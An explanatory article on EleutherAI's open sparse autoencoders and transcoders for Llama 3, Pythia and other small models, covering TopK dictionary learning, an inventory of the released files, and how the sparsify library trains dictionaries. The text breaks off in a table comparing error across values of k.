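# EleutherAI's open sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Llama 3 and Pythia

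## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the models they were trained on

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that publishes language models, datasets and tools for studying them. Since 2024 it has released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders for two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and its own Pythia. It has also released the software that trains the SAEs and transcoders and a pipeline that labels what they learn. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger model as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. A transcoder does the same for one step of the larger model's computation. Both are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute.

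### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. One way to study a neuron is to collect the passages on which it is strongly active and look for what they have in common, but often they have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

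The usual explanation is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more than d concepts, or features, by giving each its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this helps only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because otherwise the interference cancels the gain.

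Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken's team also trained models with so few neurons active at once that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. With four equally common features, A to D, that each determine the next token, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training on text prediction favours mixed neurons, and they turned to decomposing the activations of a trained model instead.

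Bricken and colleagues used dictionary learning, which assumes that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from one long, fixed list, the dictionary. The method learns this list from a large number of vectors. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sums would fit any vector. Requiring that only a few directions be active makes the problem solvable, but exact solutions still take a great deal of computation. They chose the autoencoder, an approximation that takes little computation, partly because a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot use.

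In early work, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at EleutherAI, trained SAEs on small Pythia models and scored how well a second model could predict a direction's activity from a short description of it. The SAE directions scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE brought almost no improvement. Some individual directions had clear roles. For example, one was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s".

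### The TopK autoencoder

EleutherAI's dictionaries roughly follow a recipe from OpenAI, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Let x be an activation vector with d entries, and let the SAE have n hidden units, or latents, with n much larger than d. The computation has three steps:

- Encode: a = E(x − b)
- Select: z = TopK(a)
- Decode: x̂ = Dz + b

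Each row of the matrix E determines how active one latent is on x. TopK keeps the k largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one latent adds to the output when it is active, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens, without any labels for the concepts that the latents should represent.

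In a small worked example, d = 4, n = 8, k = 2, b is zero and x = (2.7, 2.3, 0.7, 0.3). Each row of E equals the matching column of D, which is how Gao and colleagues start training.

| Latent | Direction | Value after encoding | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0.0 | 0 |
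| 5 | (−½, ½, ½, ½) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | (½, −½, ½, ½) | 0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | (−½, −½, ½, −½) | −2.3 | 0 |
| 8 | (−½, −½, −½, ½) | −2.7 | 0 |

Each encoded value is the dot product of x with the latent's direction, so latent 1 has the value (2.7 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 3. TopK ranks latents by signed value, so it drops latent 8, whose value is large but negative. The decoder then adds 3 × (½, ½, ½, ½) and 2 × (½, ½, −½, −½), which gives x̂ = (2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every entry is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. With k = 1, TopK would keep only latent 1, giving an output of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and an error of 4.16. The expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the width of the vector, is 8/4 = 2 in this example. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256.

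Older SAEs penalised the total activation of the latents instead of fixing k, and researchers had to tune the weight of the penalty. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. In their tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than the basic penalised design at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with the number of latents.

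With TopK, some latents still stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die this way. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder to match the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

Low reconstruction error is not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reproduce every vector perfectly by devoting a latent to each, but that such a dictionary would be uninformative.

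### Residual stream, MLP and transcoder

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or feedforward part, then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this for one layer as

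- x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre and the earlier positions)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Pythia differs in a detail that matters for transcoders. Its attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP reads x_pre instead of x_mid.

A dictionary can read activations at any of these places, and the name of the place is called its hookpoint. In *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the documentation of EleutherAI's training library, the hookpoint "layers.10" refers to the residual stream at layer 10, and "layers.23.mlp" refers to the MLP of layer 23. The residual stream is the default.

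A transcoder is an SAE with one change, the training target. An SAE receives a vector and has to reproduce that same vector. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output, so the error to minimise becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Encoding, selection and decoding can stay exactly as above. (Dunefsky and colleagues used the older penalty; EleutherAI uses TopK, and its skip transcoders add a linear path from input to output.)

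Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature gives rise to another. Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames before an MLP appears to activate a latent after it. An experiment can confirm the link on one sentence, but the effect passes through the MLP's many neurons, so on other text the link may vanish, or English surnames may activate the same later latent. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its column of D and the later latent's row of E. This dot product is the same for all text. It describes the transcoder, and applies to the model only as far as the transcoder faithfully reproduces the MLP.

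Greater faithfulness need not make latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from layer 15 of Pythia 410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. With samples this small, we can conclude only that the two are about equally interpretable.

To measure faithfulness, researchers replace the model's real activations with the dictionary's output and see how much worse the model predicts text. They measure prediction with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 0.25 to 0.20 on a token, the loss on that token rises from 1.39 to 1.61. The cross-entropy loss increase is the average rise over a large body of text. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo,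 Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports this increase as a percentage, between 0.43% and 1.60% for its SAEs and transcoders.

Small numbers of this kind can make a dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and found that it recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to setting the activations to zero. But GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place was what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

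The seed is the number that fixes a dictionary's random starting weights. The training error has many local minima, so two runs that differ only in their seed can settle on different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much such dictionaries differ. The answer bears on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, a question Bricken and colleagues had deliberately left open.

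### Llama 3 8B and Pythia

Llama 3 8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in April 2024. It has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so an expansion factor of 32 gives 131,072 latents. It was capable and widely used for its size, which made it a more realistic subject than the small models of earlier SAE work. Meta published the weights but not the training text, so EleutherAI trained its Llama dictionaries on RedPajama, a public corpus.

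A latent that seems dead on one corpus may activate on another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama through dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the latents in a layer never activated. On the Pile, which they considered closer to the training data, only 1% never activated.

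This uncertainty mostly goes away with Pythia, whose training data are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one set of eight on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. They also released 154 checkpoints of each model, saved at short intervals early in training and then about every 2 billion tokens. Researchers can train a dictionary on text that the model is known to have been trained on, as Paulo and Belrose did with the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, or compare dictionaries across model sizes and stages of training.

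The small models in the suite also take little compute to work with. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and a width of 768, and at an expansion factor of 32 it needs only 24,576 latents per hookpoint, so training nine dictionaries with nine seeds is practical. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 training runs of the language models, for a total of ten seeds at five sizes, so researchers can vary the model's seed as well as the dictionary's. This control makes the suite less realistic. Biderman and colleagues put consistency across sizes ahead of getting the best performance out of each model, and a result on Pythia 160M may not hold for Llama 3 8B.

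### EleutherAI and its funders

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao. Gao later led the OpenAI work on TopK autoencoders. The group released the Pile at the end of 2020, then several of the first large open language models. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, plus about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

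Most of the money for the dictionaries came from a grant for Nora Belrose to study interpretability at EleutherAI and hire others to help. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $2,642,273 over four years. The grant paid all three researchers who wrote the skip transcoder paper, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing for that work.

### Chronology

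EleutherAI's first Llama 3 8B dictionaries, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, were online by 9 July 2024. A second set, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, followed on 12 July, and on 30 July EleutherAI released the first version of its explanation pipeline, now called delphi. Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B came later that year, first *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* and then the wider *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*. The paper on the pipeline came out in October 2024 and appeared at ICML in 2025. In January 2025 EleutherAI's researchers published the seed study and the skip transcoders, releasing checkpoints for Llama 3.2 1B and promising more. The training library, sparsify, has since reached at least version 1.3.0, which trains both SAEs and transcoders.

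## What the released files contain

EleutherAI publishes its dictionaries on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each release is a repository, usually with one folder per hookpoint, and each folder holds a weights file and a short configuration file. Many repositories also have a model card, a page describing the contents. Release names end in a size, where "32x" means an expansion factor of 32 and "32k" means about 32,000 latents. The "k" in "32k" is unrelated to the k in TopK.

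EleutherAI has made at least 25 releases of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, but no single page lists them all. Its collection page, *Sparse Autoencoders*, has nine and omits every dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the Hugging Face user dlouapre, listed 21 EleutherAI releases by October 2025. At least four more are on neither list.

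| Release | Hookpoints | Latents | k | Training text | Date | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32x | Residual stream, probably every layer | 131,072 | – | – | July 2024 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, 32x-v2 | Residual stream: embeddings, odd layers 1–29, layer 24 | 131,072 | – | RedPajama v2, 8.5B tokens planned | July 2024 | Layer 24 only |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | MLP: layers 23, 29 | 131,072 | 128 | RedPajama v2 | 2024 | – |
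| Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | Residual stream and MLP: layers 23, 29 | 262,144 | Adjustable | RedPajama v2, 8.5B tokens | 2024 | Yes |
| Pythia 70M, 32k | MLP: every layer | 32,768 | 16 | The Pile, 8.2B tokens | Aug 2024 | Yes |
| Pythia 160M, 32k | Every layer; MLP according to the card | 32,768 | 32 | The Pile, 8.2B tokens | Aug 2024 | Yes |
| Pythia 410M, 65k | MLP: layer 14, perhaps others | 65,536 | – | – | Aug 2024 | – |
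| Pythia 70M deduplicated, 32k | Layer 2, perhaps others | 32,768 | – | – | Aug 2024 | – |
| Pythia 160M deduplicated, 32k | – | 32,768 | – | – | Aug 2024 | – |
| Pythia 160M, seven later releases | – | 768 to about 131,000 | 32, 64 or 128 | – | July 2025 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE, 131k | – | 131,072 | – | – | Jan 2025 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoder, 131k | – | 131,072 | – | – | Jan 2025 | – |
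| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE, 65k | MLP: layer 10, perhaps others | 65,536 | 32 | FineWeb-Edu | Jan 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, skip transcoder, 65k | MLP: layers 0–15 | 65,536 | – | FineWeb-Edu, 10B tokens | Jan 2025 | Yes |
| SmolLM2 135M, SAE, 64x | MLP: every third layer, 0–27 | 64 × width | – | – | Feb 2025 | – |
| SmolLM2 135M with random weights, SAE, 64x | MLP | 64 × width | – | FineWeb-Edu | Feb 2025 | – |
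| SmolLM2 135M, skip transcoder, 128x | – | 128 × width | – | 1B tokens | – | Yes |
| SmolLM2 135M, "mp-sae" | – | – | – | – | Aug 2025 | – |
| "sae_overlap" | Layers 0, 3, 6 and 9; MLP of layer 6 | 32,768 | 32 or 128 | – | About Jan 2025 | – |

A dash marks a value that does not appear on the card or in the file listing. "Yes" in the last column means the card lists training as complete and doesn't mention any unfinished files. Some dates are for the last update, so the first upload may have been earlier.

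### Llama 3 8B

Only one SAE in *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* is finished, so the release does not fully replace the first Llama 3 8B set, despite the "v2" in its name. EleutherAI planned to train each SAE on about 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, but according to the model card, only the layer 24 SAE was trained on all of them. The others are early checkpoints, last uploaded at step 7,000, which EleutherAI intended to replace as training continued. EleutherAI added the finished layer 24 SAE on 16 July 2024, four days after the first files. Ten months later, the repository still had the same six revisions.

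How early in training these checkpoints are is hard to tell, because the card doesn't list a batch size. EleutherAI's sparsify documentation includes an example command for this model, in which each of eight GPUs processes one 2,048-token sequence at a time and the trainer accumulates gradients over eight rounds before updating the weights. Each step therefore covers 131,072 tokens. If the real run used the same settings, 7,000 steps would cover about 0.9 billion tokens, roughly a ninth of the planned amount. The example also sets k to 192, which is a reasonable guess for the v2 set.

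EleutherAI provides 17 folders: one for the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), one for each odd layer from 1 to 29, and one for layer 24. Llama's layers run from 0 to 31, so 16 of the 32 have no dictionary, including the last two. The odd numbers probably come from a setting in sparsify that trains on every second position, with the embeddings as position 0, layer 0 as position 1, and layer 1 as position 2.

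The sparsify documentation describes the first set, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, as SAEs on the residual stream with an expansion factor of 32. It also gives a command that loads "the SAEs for all layers at once", but the command would load whatever the repository holds, so this wording alone does not show whether every layer has an SAE. A short program in the same documentation is better evidence. It runs Llama 3 8B and pairs the first SAE with the embeddings, the second with the output of layer 0, the third with the output of layer 1, and so on, which works only if no layer is skipped.

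Swapping the v2 set into that program will give wrong results, probably without an error message, because all the vectors have the same width. The dictionary for layer 1 would receive the output of layer 0, the one for layer 3 would receive the output of layer 1, and the mismatch would grow from there. Matching dictionaries to layers by name avoids this problem.

Someone who wants more fully trained SAEs for the other layers could start training from the published weights, because sparsify can fine-tune an existing SAE. This would be a new run rather than an exact continuation, because the v2 repository doesn't include the optimiser state (the running statistics that a training program keeps about each weight).

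### Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI's 32x and 64x sets for Llama 3.1 8B cover only layers 23 and 29. The 32x repository has one SAE for the MLP of each layer, and its configuration file for layer 29 gives k = 128 and an input width of 4,096. The 64x repository has four SAEs, one each for the residual stream and the MLP at both layers. It changed again in July 2025, so it may hold more by now. Each 64x SAE should have 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 latents, which matches the label "262k" on Neuronpedia's *29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K*, a page for browsing the residual-stream SAE of layer 29.

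Both sets include the two MLPs, but they differ in training loss as well as dictionary size. EleutherAI trained the wider set with MultiTopK, which lets users choose the sparsity afterwards. If the two sets give different results at the same hookpoint, the cause could therefore be the loss, the size or both. The sets are of little use for tracing a computation from layer to layer, because there are five layers without dictionaries between the two that have them.

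### Pythia

The Pythia suite goes up to 12 billion parameters, but the dictionaries only cover models up to 410 million. The original three sizes are 70M, 160M and 410M, with additional sets for the deduplicated 70M and 160M models. The later releases are all for Pythia 160M and form a small experiment on k and dictionary size. Judging by their names, three have 768 latents, with k at 32, 64 and 128, and four have k at 64, with about 4,000 to 131,000 latents. Dictionaries with 768 latents are unusual because Pythia 160M's vectors are also 768 wide, so the expansion factor is 1.

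These files are less useful than the full Pythia suite for comparing models of different sizes. The largest model with a dictionary has about six times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 170 times across the whole suite. The dictionaries also differ in their settings. EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-32k* and *sae-pythia-160m-32k* both have 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile, but k is 16 for the smaller model and 32 for the larger, and the expansion factors are 64 and about 43. If the latents of Pythia 160M turned out to be harder to interpret than those of Pythia 70M, model size would be only one of several possible reasons.

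The configuration for Pythia 70M lists the wrong expansion factor. It gives a width of 512 and 32,768 latents, but the field for the expansion factor contains 32 instead of 64. Sparsify uses the expansion factor to calculate the number of latents only when the user has not set that number directly. EleutherAI did set it, and the 32 is probably a leftover default. A program that multiplied the width by this field would expect half the latents that the file contains.

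It is also unclear which activations the Pythia 160M SAEs were trained on. According to the set's card, EleutherAI trained them on the output of each MLP, but one folder is named "layers.10", without the ".mlp" ending, which would mean the residual stream. The file size doesn't show which is right, because both kinds of vector have 768 entries. A user could find out by running each kind through the SAE and checking which one it reconstructs well. The folder for layer 2 in EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k* also lacks the ending, which matters to anyone comparing it with the standard 70M set, whose folder for layer 0 has it.

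### Other small models

EleutherAI has two releases for Llama 3.2 1B, *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* and *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*. Neither has a model card. The names show the base model, the type of dictionary and the approximate number of latents, but not the training data or the number of tokens. The skip transcoder paper is the first place to look for those details.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B is a small reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an Alibaba model on the output of its larger R1. The card of EleutherAI's *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* has loading instructions but no training details, apart from a tag from EleutherAI for the dataset, a 10-billion-token sample of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. The figure of k = 32 comes from a user's account of an exploratory project, *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*

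The matching skip transcoders have a better card, which includes a measure of quality. This is rare among these releases. The measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the vectors that the transcoder has to predict. A perfect fit scores 0, and always guessing the mean scores 1. EleutherAI reports a range from 0.01 to 0.37, so these transcoders leave between 1% and 37% of the variance in their MLPs' outputs unexplained. The card doesn't give the value for each layer, which a user would need. It also refers to "the first 15 MLPs", but EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* contains 16 folders, for layers 0 to 15. Perhaps someone read the last index as a count. The model has 28 layers, so the upper 12 have no transcoder in this release. Unlike the Llama 3 8B v2 set, the repository includes an 828 MB optimiser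 file.

SmolLM2 135M, from Hugging Face, is the smallest of the newer models. EleutherAI's *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x* covers every third MLP, ten of the 30 in total. A companion set, trained on a copy of the model with random weights, serves as a baseline. According to the card for *skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x*, EleutherAI trained it on one billion tokens (about an eighth as many as the Pythia SAEs) and normalised the inputs and outputs. Users would have to rescale their activations in the same way before using the transcoder.

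EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* is more like a research archive than a finished product. Its folders hold dictionaries with k = 32 and k = 128, including some trained with different seeds. Its listing omits the base model's name.

### Checking the names against the file sizes

The size of a weight file provides a rough check on the number of latents. An SAE consists almost entirely of the encoder matrix E and the decoder matrix D, each with one entry for every pair of a latent and an input coordinate. For a Llama 3 8B SAE with an expansion factor of 32, the calculation is

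- latents: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072
- entries in E: 131,072 × 4,096 = 536,870,912
- entries in E and D: 2 × 536,870,912 = 1,073,741,824
- size at 4 bytes per entry: 4,294,967,296 bytes, or about 4.3 GB

EleutherAI lists layer 3 of the v2 set at 4.3 GB. The offset b has only 4,096 entries, too few to visibly affect that size. Each dictionary in the v2 set has more than an eighth as many weights as the language model it was trained on, and the 17 together have over twice as many as the model.

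EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-410m-65k* passes the same test, as do two smaller files.

| Dictionary | Width | Latents | Weights | Expected size | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B v2, layer 3 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 1,073.7 million | 4.29 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Pythia 410M, layer 14 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 134.2 million | 536.9 MB | 537 MB |
| Pythia 70M deduplicated, layer 2 | 512 | 32,768 | 33.6 million | 134.2 MB | 134 MB |
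| "sae_overlap", layer 6, seed 3 | 768 (inferred) | 32,768 | 50.3 million | 201.3 MB | 201 MB |

The last row reverses the calculation, going from file size to vector width. EleutherAI lists the file at 201 MB, and its name implies 32,768 latents. If that count is right, the vectors must be 768 wide, which fits Pythia 160M but also the smallest GPT-2.

The same repository has a 411 MB folder with a transcoder for layer 6. The optimiser and training-state files take up about 207.5 MB, which leaves 203.5 MB, about 2 MB more than a plain transcoder needs. A skip connection would add a 768 × 768 matrix of about 2.4 MB, so this is probably a skip transcoder, though it isn't named as one.

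File size doesn't indicate how well a dictionary works. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the early checkpoint for layer 3 is as large as a finished SAE would be.

### Licences

The MIT licence tag appears on the v2 set for Llama 3 8B, both Llama 3.1 8B sets, the standard Pythia 70M and 160M sets and both DeepSeek sets. This licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Pythia 410M set, the deduplicated 70M set, the 64x set for SmolLM2 and "sae_overlap" have no licence tag, and the two Llama 3.2 1B releases have no model card at all. EleutherAI probably means these files to be just as open, but without a licence, copyright law generally doesn't let others redistribute or adapt them. The MIT licence covers only the dictionaries. Running them on Llama also requires Meta's weights,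 which come under Meta's own terms.

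## How the sparsify library trains a dictionary

EleutherAI trains its dictionaries with sparsify, a Python library run with a single command. The user names a language model and a dataset, and the library trains one dictionary for each hookpoint. Most of the method comes from Gao and colleagues. The main practical choice is to compute the language model's activations during training and discard them after use instead of storing them.

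### One training step

A run repeats the same steps on one batch of text after another:

1. Split the text into tokens and cut it into passages of equal length, for example 2,048 tokens.
2. Run the language model on the passages. Its weights are frozen, so training never changes it.
3. Read one vector x per token at each hookpoint.
4. Encode each vector, apply TopK and decode, which gives the output x̂.
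5. Compute the squared error between x̂ and the target (x for an SAE, the MLP's output for a transcoder).
6. Work out how a small change to each of the dictionary's weights would affect the error (the gradient), and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The encoder adds an offset c that is not in Gao and colleagues' formula for TopK, so the encoded values are E(x − b) + c. In *SAE Incorrect Fields*, the Hugging Face user dhruvbpai posted a printout of an EleutherAI dictionary that includes this offset. Gao and colleagues found that c made no difference to the final error, although training was slightly slower without it.

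For most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier work had used 2,048 or 4,096. Large batches let many GPUs share the work, and with suitable settings the batch size had little effect on the final error. The sparsify example for Llama 3 8B uses the same batch size but divides it into 64 passages of 2,048 tokens instead of 2,048 passages of 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that 64 tokens were too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Longer passages help with this but make the text in each batch less varied.

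### Starting weights and the length of directions

In the OpenAI recipe, each latent starts with a random direction of length 1 in the decoder D, and its row in the encoder E points the same way. The two can drift apart later. The offset b starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Matching the encoder to the decoder lowered the error substantially in Gao and colleagues' tests. Scaling the encoder so that the first outputs were about as long as the inputs had no effect, or a slightly harmful one. (Skip transcoders start with a decoder of zeros instead.)

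After every update, the recipe rescales each column of D to length 1. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, which penalises total activation, need this step because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every column of D, halving the penalty without changing the output. TopK has no such penalty, so the step is optional, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it lowered the error slightly. EleutherAI does the same in at least some releases. Decoder normalisation is switched on in the saved settings for its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary at layer 29 and its Pythia 70M dictionary at layer 0.

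Rescaling interferes slightly with Adam, the optimiser in the OpenAI recipe. Adam sizes each update using running averages of past gradients. Part of each gradient would only change a column's length, which rescaling undoes, but that part would still affect the averages. Gao and colleagues therefore remove that part before passing the gradient to Adam.

### Latents that stop activating

With TopK, only the k selected latents receive a gradient on a given token. If k is 192 and there are 131,072 latents, that is about 0.15% of all latents. A latent that is never selected receives no gradient, so it tends to stay unselected.

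Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not been active for some long stretch of text, typically 10 million tokens. Their remedy, AuxK, gives dead latents a separate task. Let e = x − x̂ be the error that the active latents leave behind. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest encoded values, usually 512 of them, and decodes them into an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

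with α usually 1/32. This adds about 10% to the computing cost.

The eight-latent example from earlier, with x = (2.7, 2.3, 0.7, 0.3) and k = 2, left an error of (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2). Suppose latent 6, with direction (½, −½, ½, ½) and encoded value 0.7, is dead. Its estimate of the error is (0.35, −0.35, 0.35, 0.35), which has the right sign in every entry except the last. Training on the extra loss therefore lowers the last entry of the direction more than it changes the others, which turns the direction towards the error. After many such updates on different tokens, the latent may become useful enough to reach the top k again.

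EleutherAI doesn't always use AuxK. It trained its January 2025 skip transcoders on squared error alone. Its researchers have since reduced dead latents by using two other optimisers, Muon and Signum, and by starting with a high k and lowering it during training.

### Why sparsify has no L1 penalty

EleutherAI does not plan to support the L1 penalty because it considers TopK a Pareto improvement, meaning better in some respects and worse in none. The same example shows how L1 shrinks activations. Latents 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions and encoded values of 3 and 2, which minimize the squared error for those directions. Adding 0.4 times the sum of the activations to the loss lowers the best values to 2.8 and 1.8 and raises the squared error from 0.16 to 0.24.

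Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activations that gave the lowest error. In SAEs trained with L1, the improved activations were higher on average than the original ones. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why TopK did better.

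"Pareto improvement" fairly describes TopK against the basic L1 design, but not against L1 methods in general. Gated SAEs also train with an L1 penalty, but they avoid the shrinkage by deciding which latents are active separately from how active they are. With 32,768 latents, they matched TopK in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. TopK also has the drawback of assigning exactly k latents to every token, however simple or complicated its context, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. *BatchTopK* describes a variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of latents can vary by token and k is only the average. Paulo and Belrose later found that TopK dictionaries also depend more on the seed, which is another disadvantage.

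### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate that still worked was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. Sparsify sets its default rates by the same rule, so quadrupling the number of latents halves the default rate.

The library applies the rule separately at each hookpoint. In Pythia 70M, for example, the residual stream is 512 wide and the MLP's inner layer is 2,048 wide. At an expansion factor of 32, the residual stream dictionary would have 16,384 latents and the MLP dictionary 65,536, so the MLP dictionary would train at half the learning rate. If the user sets the learning rate or the number of latents by hand, the library uses that value at every hookpoint.

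Wider dictionaries also need more text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Going from 32,768 latents to 262,144 would therefore take about 3.5 to 4 times as many tokens. EleutherAI trained its 32,768-latent Pythia dictionaries on 8.2 billion tokens and its 262,144-latent Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries on 8.5 billion. The comparison is rough because the language models differ, but the Llama dictionaries were probably further from convergence when training stopped.

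### Computing activations instead of storing them

Many SAE libraries run the language model once, save its activations to disk and train from the saved copy. For the 8.5 billion tokens of the Llama 3.1 8B run, at two bytes per number, the copy would take up

- one layer: 8.5 billion × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 TB
- all 32 layers: 32 × 70 TB ≈ 2.2 PB

Sparsify needs no disk space for activations, which makes large models practical for a group without a large storage system. But every new trial on the same model and text has to run the language model again, a disadvantage EleutherAI acknowledges. Comparing three values of k takes three runs, because the library can't use different settings for different hookpoints within one run.

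The share of computation spent on the language model depends on how many dictionaries train together. A language model's forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Llama 3 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token. The encoder of a dictionary with 131,072 latents needs about 1.1 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass accounts for much of the computation in training a dictionary if the software skips the latents that TopK has set to zero. A run that trains one dictionary this way spends most of its computation on the language model, so reusing saved activations would make later trials need much less. With 16 dictionaries, the encoders together need about as much computation as the single model pass they share, so saved activations would help less.

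Storage is much less of an obstacle for small models. EleutherAI ran one set of experiments on SmolLM2 135M, whose activation vectors have 576 dimensions, with about 0.33 billion tokens per run. One layer's activations would take up about 0.4 TB and fit on a single disk. The lack of a cache is most wasteful in experiments like this, which test many settings on a small model. Caching has been on EleutherAI's to-do list since the library's early days and was still there in version 1.3.0.

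### One dictionary for several values of k

Users can change k after training, but an ordinary TopK dictionary copes badly with a much larger k. Gao and colleagues found that the error kept falling for values slightly above the one used in training and then got substantially worse. The eight-latent example has the same problem, because the extra latents overlap with those already active:

| k | Latents active | Squared error |
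|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.16 |
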